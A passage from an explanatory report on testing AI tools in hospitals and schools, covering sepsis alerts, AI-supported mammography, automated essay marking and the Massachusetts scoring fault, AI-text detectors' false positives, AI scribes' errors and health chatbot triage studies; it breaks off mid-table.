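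The trial took place three years before version 2 came out, so a version that had done badly in Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. In an announcement by Case Western Reserve University, Tarabichi argues that other studies had tested the score in isolation, which is not how a hospital would use it. That is a fair criticism of relying on accuracy alone, but the trial covered only one emergency department. Its patients also got the flag and the pharmacist together, so the pharmacist may account for much of the benefit. A larger trial could separate the two effects. Columbia University's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients* describes such a design for a simpler kind of sepsis alert, with 25,668 patients assigned to a nurse alert, a doctor alert, both or neither.

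The strongest evidence of this kind comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers.

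The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the interval's upper end of 1.18 is just inside that limit. The trial therefore shows that AI did not make screening much worse on this measure, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) adds that an earlier analysis found a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload.

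A silent trial could have measured how well the software reads mammograms alone, but not how radiologists perform when they see its marks or whether it is safe for one radiologist to read a mammogram without a colleague. The published trial needed so many women because interval cancers are rare, with roughly 80 to 90 in each group of 53,000. No single hospital could repeat it, so a buyer has to rely on the published result and check how closely its own plans match what it tested. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara 1.7.0. The trial did not test later versions or the use of the software to replace both radiologists.

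Sepsis is common enough for a hospital group to run a useful trial of its own. If the group already plans to introduce alerts ward by ward, it can randomly choose which wards go first and compare them with the wards still waiting. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a 2026 trial protocol from the Pennsylvania health system UPMC, describes a similar approach to opioid overdoses. UPMC ran its own risk model silently for four months, and its researchers then designed a trial that randomly assigns whole primary care practices to one of three groups.

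## Checking automated marking and AI-text detectors in schools

An exam authority can test essay-marking software on its own pupils' work, much as a hospital tests a sepsis score on its own patients. But the authority has a less reliable standard to test against. Doctors can check a patient's chart for an infection, whereas the authority can only compare the software's mark with another person's judgement of the essay.

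### How an engine learns to mark

Texas has published an unusually detailed account of its scoring engine, which has marked most of the written answers in the state's STAAR tests since December 2023. Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers from one spring, including 3.2 million essays. For each essay question, the process goes roughly like this:

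1. Two people mark each of a few thousand essays.
2. Software converts each essay into numbers that describe its spelling, grammar, sentence variety, paragraphing and meaning.
3. Training adjusts two models, one for each reader, until their outputs fit the readers' marks. The engine combines the two outputs into one mark.
4. Cambium Assessment, the company that runs the engine, compares the engine's marks with people's marks on essays it kept out of the training.

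Cambium trains its marking engine on essays marked by human readers, first with essays from a trial of the question and again with essays from the live test. The engine then re-marks every answer. Nobody gives it a definition of a good argument, so it learns only which features of an essay go with high marks from those readers.

People also mark at least a quarter of the answers, and their marks replace the engine's. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that these include answers with unusual wording and answers the engine marked with low confidence, often because they are on the border between two marks. Another 10% or so are a random sample, which the state uses to check the engine.

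### Quadratic weighted kappa

Developers usually report agreement with human markers as quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It squares the difference between the two marks for each essay, adds up the squares, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − (observed total / total expected by chance)

*Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment* (2026) explains that an agreement value of 1 is perfect, values near 0 are no better than chance, and negative values mean systematic disagreement. Suppose a teacher and two engines mark six essays on a six-point scale.

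| Essay | Teacher | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total of squared differences | | 6 | 25 |

The chance figure comes from comparing each of the teacher's six marks with each of the engine's six. For either engine, the 36 squared differences add up to 210, an average of 5.83, so six random pairs would give about 35. Engine A never gives the same mark as the teacher, yet its QWK is 1 − 6/35 = 0.83. Engine B gives the same mark five times out of six, but its QWK is only 1 − 25/35 = 0.29, because its one error is five marks, which becomes 25 when squared.

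An engine can therefore have a high QWK and still differ slightly from human readers on many essays. On the Texas third-grade essay, the engine's mark for ideas, which runs from 0 to 6, had a QWK of 0.87 in a random sample of 29,625 essays, well above the 0.70 the state requires. The engine gave the same mark as the human readers on just 59% of the essays. It was one mark off on 34% and at least two marks off on 7%, or about 2,100 essays. Human readers also disagree with each other. The two readers each gave a mark from 0 to 3, and their marks matched on 68% of the essays. The engine's two models matched their own readers on 70% and 74%.

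QWK also depends on how much the pupils differ, which *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists among the measure's known limits. If a teacher gives three essays a 3 and three a 4, and an engine swaps the two marks every time, the engine is never more than one mark off, like Engine A. But its squared differences total 6, while chance would now give only 3, so the QWK is 1 − 6/3 = −1. A school whose pupils all write at a similar level should expect a lower QWK than the state reports, even if the engine's errors are no larger there.

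### Why agreement does not make the marks valid

An engine can agree perfectly with human markers and still give bad marks. Suppose every reader takes a point off for dialect grammar, however good the argument is. An engine trained on those marks will probably do the same, and its QWK will be high because it is compared with marks that have the same bias. *Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) warns that a high kappa may mean the engine is perpetuating bias, but it goes too far when it treats a QWK of 0.81 as a sign of very high bias. A fair engine trained on fair marks would also have a high QWK. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check the human marks against other evidence, such as marks from readers with different training or the pupils' results in later courses.

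Human marks also contain ordinary mistakes. Uto (2026) points out in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* that this makes it unclear what QWK an engine could reach and what level is good enough. Agreement between two human readers can underestimate the maximum, because both make mistakes and an ideal engine would make none. An engine that agrees with each reader more often than they agree with each other may therefore still have room to improve.

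A good result also applies only to the engine and questions tested. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) had general-purpose language models mark university students' work and found QWKs between −0.04 and 0.02, no better than chance. Newer models may do much better, but a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot can't rely on the figures for the Texas engine.

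### The faulty essays in Massachusetts

Massachusetts had good evidence that automated marking agreed with expert markers before it relied on the technology. A memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019) described very high agreement in a pilot on one essay question. The state then tried the engine on nearly 400,000 more answers. These tests could not protect pupils from a technical fault years later.

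In July 2025, a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' marks on the state's MCAS tests didn't fit their essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that the district's assistant superintendent re-marked three of them. Two were off by one and two points, and the third, which had received 0 out of 7, deserved a 6. The state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and found about 1,400 wrongly scored essays among 750,000. They came from 145 districts, which makes nearly ten per district. (The state described the effect as one or two students per district, which doesn't fit its own totals.)

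About 0.19% of the essays, or one in 536, were faulty. A random sample of 100 essays would have about a 17% chance (1 − 0.99813¹⁰⁰) of including at least one faulty essay.

| Share of essays with a fault | Chance that 100 random essays include one | Essays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.19% (Massachusetts) | 17% | about 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

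Re-marking 1,600 essays at five minutes each takes about 130 hours, which a state can easily manage before it releases results for 750,000. A single district has to re-mark a much larger share of its essays. If ten of a district's 5,000 essays are marked wrongly, it has to re-mark about 1,300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

Reviewers also have to recognise the faults. In Lowell only one of the three errors was obvious, and the other two could have passed for ordinary differences of opinion. If reviewers recognise a third of the faulty essays, the state needs to sample about 4,800 essays.

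Massachusetts already had a much larger check. According to the state, people mark 10% of the essays after the engine has, and compare the results. If those 75,000 essays were a random sample, they would have included about 140 faulty ones. The check may have missed these because they were too few to noticeably change the averages. If 7% of essays normally show a gap of two or more marks, as in the Texas sample, 75,000 essays will produce more than 5,000 such gaps, and nobody will notice another 140. The state would have had a better chance of finding the fault by individually reading the essays with the largest gaps. Similarly, a district can list every essay of reasonable length that received a zero and ask the pupils' own teachers to look at them.

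### What appeals in Texas can show

In Texas, parents and districts can pay for a person to re-mark an answer. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that the Dallas school district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. In 2024, scores rose on about 43% of more than 4,600 tests. At one high school, scores rose on 22 of 59 tests, and seven pupils went from failing an English exam to passing it.

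These results don't show that the engine marks a third of all tests wrongly, because districts usually submit tests whose scores they think are likely to rise, and the state charges $50 for each one that doesn't. The state also never lowers a score on appeal, so the results reveal only marks that were too low. People had originally marked some of the tests submitted across the state.

Even randomly chosen essays would often get a higher mark under these rules. In the spring 2024 sample, the engine and the human readers gave different marks for ideas on 41% of third-grade essays. Their average marks were nearly the same, so the human mark was probably higher on about a fifth of the essays. A Texas court made a related point in July 2025 when it ruled against districts that had sued over the tests. A re-mark shows whether the engine and a person agree, but not necessarily which was right.

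Of more than 3 million tests statewide, roughly 21,600 had been submitted for rescoring by late July 2025, and nearly 6,200 of those received higher scores. If every test were rescored, the share with higher scores could be as low as 0.2% or many times higher, depending on how many of the unsubmitted tests would also gain marks.

Dallas's third-grade results are harder to dismiss. The district submitted about 450 tests from that grade for re-marking, and 85% received higher scores. Nearly 40% rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* puts the district's enrollment at about 139,000 pupils, so perhaps 10,000 are in third grade. If nearly 180 third graders gained four points or more, almost 2% of the grade were first marked far too low, not counting any pupils whose tests the district didn't submit.

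One possible cause is the rules that give some essays an automatic zero. The engine gives a zero to any essay of eight words or fewer, and to any that consists mostly of text copied from the passage or the question. The state does not send these essays to a human reader and leaves them out of its published agreement rates. In spring 2024, such rules covered 10% of all essays and nearly 16% of those from third grade. Most of these zeros may well be right, and the state could check by having people mark a random sample of a few hundred.

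Since December 2025, Texas has re-marked a pupil's essay, without waiting for an appeal, whenever the total score is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This helps the pupils for whom a single mark matters most, even if their parents don't know they can appeal. But it misses many of the worst errors, because a pupil who should have had six more points will often be too far below the boundary to qualify.

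In September 2026, Texas raised the scores of about 27,200 pupils, or 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, which improved several districts' ratings. The scoring engine doesn't seem to have caused the changes. The Texas Tribune reports that, according to the state, the engine had marked none of the answers involved. They were typed answers of a number, a word or a short phrase, and the state's experts decided to accept some that the original rules had not allowed for, such as "ferst" for "first". The state has an interest in defending its engine, but a district could refute its account by producing one essay from among the rescored answers. Unless a district does so, the changes are evidence about the answer key for short questions, not about how well the engine marks essays.

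### Detectors and false accusations

Many schools also use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote an essay. Most are models trained on examples of human and machine writing. If a detector mistakes a pupil's own work for machine writing, the pupil may be accused of cheating.

Workado, a US company, sold a detector that it said was more than 98% accurate across "all types of text", according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the FTC announced that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose text, about as good as tossing a coin. The agency alleged that the company had trained or tuned the model to work only on academic writing. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz dates the final order August 28, 2025. The FTC says the order allows Workado to claim a level of accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and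 requires it to keep that evidence.

Neither figure gives a school the information it needs. The detector may have done better on essays than on general text because essays are closer to its training material. A single accuracy figure also combines two different kinds of error. Among 1,000 essays, 98% accuracy means 20 mistakes, which could be 20 undetected machine-written essays or 20 pupils wrongly accused.

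A school should ask for a detector's false-positive rate, the share of human-written essays that it flags as AI-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written and the detector flags 90 of them. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human-written essays, so 9 of its 99 flags (9%) are wrong. With a rate of 5%, it flags 45 human-written essays, so 45 of its 135 flags (a third) are wrong.

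| AI-written essays in 1,000 | False-positive rate | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 100 | 5% | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 20 | 1% | 18 | 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 5% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

As with sepsis alerts, a flag is weaker evidence where true cases are rare. A pupil's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with every essay checked. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a pupil who writes 20 essays in a year has an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once if the errors are independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because a pupil whose natural style resembles a machine's may be flagged repeatedly. Teachers should therefore be careful about treating a second flag as confirmation of the first.

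### What independent tests have found

The best commercial detectors now have false-positive rates well below 1% in most tests. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three of them on texts from before 2020. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) used applications submitted to a US master's programme before ChatGPT's release. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested detectors on passages by well-known writers. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) and *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) both used abstracts of research papers.

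| Test | Human-written texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages in six genres | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 2.2% |
| Isley and colleagues | Admissions essays, 2020 to 2022 | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | Not tested |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts, 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
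| *Large Language Model Turnover* | 5,000 abstracts | 0.02% | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these texts came from schoolchildren. Jabarian and Imas also chose each detector's threshold separately for every genre, on the same passages they used to test it, which favours the detectors. Isley and colleagues come closest to a school's situation. They counted an applicant as flagged if the detector flagged any one of at least five essays, but they included only the clearest verdicts. The rates were considerably higher when they added essays that a detector labelled a mixture of human and AI writing, so a school has to decide in advance which labels count as an accusation.

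Detectors keep their false-positive rates low by letting some AI writing through. Epoch AI found that the three products caught nearly everything that models wrote from a simple prompt, but missed 10% to 18% when the model imitated a particular author. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written text through a "humanizer", a program designed to evade detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged 4% or less of it. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust against a different humanizer, so a school can't assume that a detector found to be robust will stay that way.

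Text that a person wrote and a machine then revised is the hardest case for detectors. *Large Language Model Turnover* treats Pangram's failure to flag 26% to 45% of AI-rewritten abstracts as a fault. Karr and colleagues instead see a danger in the two detectors flagging 38% to 80% of abstracts that a model had only revised. The prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, so the edits went beyond correcting spelling. Whether such a flag is correct depends on the school's rules, and a school that lets pupils polish their writing with AI can't enforce those rules with a detector that flags polished writing.

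### Second-language writers

The best-known evidence of bias dates from 2023, when Times Higher Education's *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'* reported that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by Chinese students as AI-written. Pratama's *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (2025) tested GPTZero and two other tools on research abstracts and also found that errors fell disproportionately on non-native authors. Isley and colleagues used newer versions of commercial detectors and found no sign of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants or those who had taken an English test.

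The choice of detector probably explains much of this disagreement. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. False-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. When professional editors improved the English, some detectors became more likely to flag the same manuscripts and others became less likely to. The study has no comparison group of native speakers, so it can't measure bias, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. But it shows that a school could do great harm by choosing a detector without testing it.

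The 2023 figure no longer fairly describes the best products. Still, applicants to a master's programme write much better English than most 13-year-olds who are learning it. A district can test a detector on its own pupils' writing if it has essays from before November 2022 or can collect some in a supervised classroom. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 essays by English learners with no false flags to show that the rate for that group is below 1%. HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* mentions a study that found no false positives in 160 student assignments, which is reassuring but rules out only rates above about 2%.

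### What a school should require

A school or exam authority that uses automated marking should have people re-mark a random sample before it releases the results. The sample should include the automatic zeros, and the reviewers should not see the engine's marks. They should be free to give a lower mark as well as a higher one, and somebody should read every essay where the two marks differ widely. A state can organise this for all its districts, and a district that can't afford to have 1,600 essays re-marked should ask to see the state's results.

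For each question, the authority should then publish how often the engine matched the human mark, was one mark off, or was off by more. QWK can go next to these figures but shouldn't replace them. For a detector, the school should publish the false-positive rate on its own pupils' work, with a separate rate for English learners and the number of essays behind each. Jabarian and Imas suggest first setting a cap on false accusations, such as 0.5%, and then checking how much AI writing a detector still catches within that limit. This order is sensible because a school that looks at the detection rate first may persuade itself to accept more false accusations.

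Pupils also need an appeal they can use. The principal of the Dallas high school doubted that its parents, most of whom have low incomes, would risk $50 on a second opinion. In Texas the new results also arrive weeks after the school year ends, when a pupil may already be assigned to a remedial class. An appeal should be free, and a person should decide it before the mark has any consequences. In New Jersey, where machines also mark most of the writing in state tests, the head of the largest teachers' union wants a person to check the work of every pupil who fails. This check would have caught the zero in Lowell if the zero had made the pupil fail, and it doesn't depend on a parent or teacher noticing a mistake.

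An appeal against a detector needs evidence from outside the detector. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories and the pupil's explanation of the work, and conclude that a score alone should never be treated as proof of misconduct. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, adds that records of keystrokes and pauses can help distinguish real composition from copying. A teacher's impression is much weaker evidence. When Isley and colleagues asked admissions staff to pick out the AI-written essays, their AUROC, measured against GPTZero's verdicts, was only 0.70. A school with no drafts, no revision history and no time to talk to the pupil should drop the accusation.

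## Testing systems that write notes, advice and lessons

A school can compare an essay marker's mark or a detector's label with an answer key. Hospitals and schools also use systems that write whole paragraphs. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, a health chatbot advises people on whether they need a doctor, and an AI tutor explains a maths problem to a pupil who is stuck.

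Nobody can write a complete answer key for such text, because many different answers are acceptable. Two good doctors would write up the same consultation in different words and a different order. Omissions are also impossible to detect from the output alone. If a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and the scribe leaves it out, the note still reads well, and only someone who knows what the patient said can spot the gap. And because these models usually pick their words partly at random, the same question can get a good answer in one test and a bad answer in the next.

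### Marking text without an answer key

A hospital or school can still test such a system with a procedure like this:

1. Draw a random sample of real tasks, including awkward ones such as telephone consultations and visits with an interpreter. Don't use examples that the seller picked.
2. Write a marking guide before anyone sees the output. For each task, list the facts that the text must contain and the errors that would matter.
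3. Have two clinicians or teachers mark each text separately. Mix in texts that people wrote, and don't tell the markers which are which.
4. Measure how often the markers agree, and ask a third person to settle the rest.
5. Put each question to the system several times and in several wordings.
6. If another model does the marking, check its marks against people's.

An error rate can depend heavily on the marking guide. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. They had an AI model search the resulting 565 notes for errors, then had models review the suspected errors. On a sample of the notes, one reviewing model upheld 9% of the suspected errors when told to reject anything it defensibly could, and 79% when given lenient instructions. The share of sampled notes with at least one error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending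 on the standard. A seller and a critic could honestly report very different error rates for the same notes, so a buyer who is given an error rate should ask to see the marking guide.

Raw agreement between markers can look better than it is. Suppose two doctors each decide whether 100 notes contain a serious error.

| | Second doctor: error | Second doctor: no error |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor: error | 15 | 5 |
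| First doctor: no error | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 85 notes. But the first doctor finds errors in 20% of notes and the second in 25%, so by chance alone they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65% of them. Cohen's kappa, a simpler relative of the QWK used for essay marks, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

If kappa is close to zero, the hospital should rewrite the guide before it draws any conclusion about the software. General quality scales carry a risk of such low agreement. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which two raters scored 220 emergency department notes on the PDQI-9, the scale researchers use most for AI scribes. The two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.07.

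Written criteria seem to make models agree much more closely when they grade notes. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade how much it would matter if a note got a particular detail wrong. A pair of models agreed with a kappa of 0.18 without written criteria, and a different pair, grading different details, agreed with a kappa of 0.66 with them.

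### Why one try is not enough

Even the best models can be much less reliable than they appear from a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four, and each group tests the same skill with different names, order or layout. The researchers put each question to 18 models six times, then calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times.

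| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Gemini 4 Carbon scored almost as well as GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but the two were 12 points apart when they had to be right every time.

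If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, it would get all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because most of its errors are repeated failures on the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every run, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question reveals only the erratic failures, but rewording it can reveal the consistent ones, because a model that failed one question in a group usually got the other three right.

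These percentages don't apply to clinical notes, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, and about three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. A hospital can still use the method of asking the same question repeatedly. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice one time in ten on a particular question, asking five times has a 41% chance of revealing it, and asking 20 times has an 88% chance. But ten questions asked 30 times each are not 300 independent cases, so finding no dangerous answers doesn't support the 1% upper bound that the rule of three would give for 300 separate patients.

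### When another model does the marking

Few hospitals can pay doctors to mark thousands of replies, so testers increasingly use a model to mark them. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, then had another company's model recheck the answers Gemini had marked wrong. Only about 3% of those looked possibly right. That is reassuring, but the recheck could not detect wrong answers that Gemini had accepted, and most of the questions had short answers.

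Clinical notes are much harder for a model to mark. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and measured how often the marking model gave the flawed note a lower score. Random guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Eight marking methods scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was something added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. An omission leaves no text for the model to examine, and rewording the question put to the model or taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem.

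The remedy that helped was to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one, though this still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version caught 25% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the good notes. Another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Fox works at Composo, which makes tools for evaluating AI, and so has an interest in finding that ordinary models used as markers fail. But the team published its test notes and prompts, so others can repeat the work.

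A hospital can check the model it uses to mark notes by taking 50 good notes, deleting one important fact from each and counting how many the model flags. Someone has to confirm that each fact is gone. In one study, researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and 44% of their attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

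### What AI scribes invent and leave out

The recent measurements of AI scribes differ in who judged the notes and what they compared them with.

| | Taylor and colleagues | Ontario's auditor | *One note in three* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 356 from real visits, summer 2024 | Two simulated visits, 20 products | 565 from 142 consultations, 3 products, summer 2026 |
| Judge | The doctor who saw the patient | Medical evaluators | AI models, with two clinicians checking samples |
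| Compared with | The doctor's memory | The recordings | The transcript |
| Left out | Something in 18% of notes | Mental health details, 17 of 20 products | Something in 15% of notes |
| Invented | Something in 11.5% of notes | Something, 9 of 20 products | 29% of all errors were additions |

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis. Doctors there judged that 5.3% of the AI-drafted notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. The doctors typically reviewed a note about four hours after the visit, without a recording, so they may have missed details they had forgotten.

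In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed error in 31% of the notes. The rate falls to 25% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not need to invent. Two products wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. Another note recorded an aspirin allergy when the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible. That patient had chest pain and might have needed aspirin. The researchers consider 31% a minimum because the strict review rejected some real errors. Two clinicians looked at 13 of the rejected items and thought all 13 were real errors.

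The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province tested 20 AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. In notes from 12 of the 20, evaluators found a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score, against 30% for a business presence in Ontario, and a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. The companies also produced the test notes in their own offices and signed a statement that they had not edited them. They could have run each recording ten times and submitted the best note, so a buyer should insist on running the test itself.

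Participants in a meeting of the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, pointed out that the Ontario findings apply only to tools in use up to the summer of 2025. The products may have improved since then.

The unit used to count errors matters here as much as it did for the error rate that Pieces advertised. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study, by researchers with ties to a vendor, that found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each note had 30 sentences and the errors were independent, 36% of notes would contain invented content.

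Doctors' own notes contain errors too, so the test needs to compare AI notes with notes that people wrote. *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study in which 30 raters, who didn't know the source, compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes from 18 clinicians. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale. But in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient clinic, the AI notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes scored 34.6.

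The second comparison's small size, only 18 pairs of notes, may explain some of the difference, and so may the choice of human notes. According to NEJM Clinician, clinicians in the larger study wrote their notes from recordings, and some of the visits included accents, background noise or masks. The outpatient clinic compared its AI scribe with the notes its staff normally write, which is closer to what a hospital wants to know before buying a scribe.

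### Why the recording has to be kept

Checking a note for inventions or omissions requires a record of what people said. This became a public issue in 2024 because of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcriptions contained whole phrases that nobody had said. Fortune (2024) reported that developers saw such inventions mostly around pauses, background sounds and music, and that OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts". By then, more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were using a medical tool that Nabla had built on Whisper.

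Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and said it was working on the problem. But ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* reported that the tool erased the original audio. Without the audio, a hospital can check whether the note matches the transcript, but not whether either matches what was said in the consultation. If the software transcribes a dose of "fifteen" as "fifty", the error appears in both the transcript and the note.

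There are good reasons to delete recordings of people talking about their health. A sensible compromise is to keep a random sample, with the patients' consent, and delete it once somebody has marked the notes against it. The hospital should agree this with the seller before the first consultation, because it can't recover deleted audio.

Even a perfect sound recording can lack details that belong in the note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a test on 100 simulated conversations about patients' medicines, in which much of the information was on the packaging. The scribe left out 10 of 2,160 details when it had video and 358 when it had only sound. A reviewer with only the audio couldn't have detected many of those 358 omissions either.

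### Health chatbots on their own

OpenAI's main public test of health advice is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic conversations that it released in 2025. *Introducing HealthBench*, on the company's forum, says that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the test applies about 48,000 criteria, or roughly ten per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades the responses, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. Responses from GPT-4.1 and o3, another OpenAI model, scored higher than those written by physicians.

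OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant to free users in May 2026. The company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that the model did about as well on a set of health tests as OpenAI's latest frontier models, and substantially better than the version from March.

An independent test of triage advice was much less favourable. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes it as the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched that January. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 60 cases, presented each in 16 variations and compared the 960 replies with the judgement of three physicians. The chatbot did well on cases of moderate urgency. But it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies and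 too urgent in 65% of the cases that could wait.

Both sets of results can be right, because HealthBench gives points for many qualities, including clear communication. A reply could earn most of the points and still tell someone with an emergency to go to bed, so a buyer should ask for a separate result on emergencies. The triage test's 52% is based only on the emergencies among its 60 cases, so it covers far fewer than 960 different situations, even though the test collected 960 replies.

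*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) makes a more basic objection. The triage test required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and didn't allow it to ask questions. A chatbot that would normally have asked about chest pain had to guess instead. The objection is fair, and a hospital that repeats the test should allow free replies. But a test that allows the chatbot to ask questions also needs somebody to answer them, and real patients may answer badly. (OpenAI has also replaced the models behind ChatGPT since then, so neither side's figures describe the current product.)

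### Health chatbots with people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, tested what happens when ordinary people ask LLMs for medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden and very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to decide what might be wrong and whether to stay at home, call an ambulance or do something in between. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge.

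| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model names one when it gets the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
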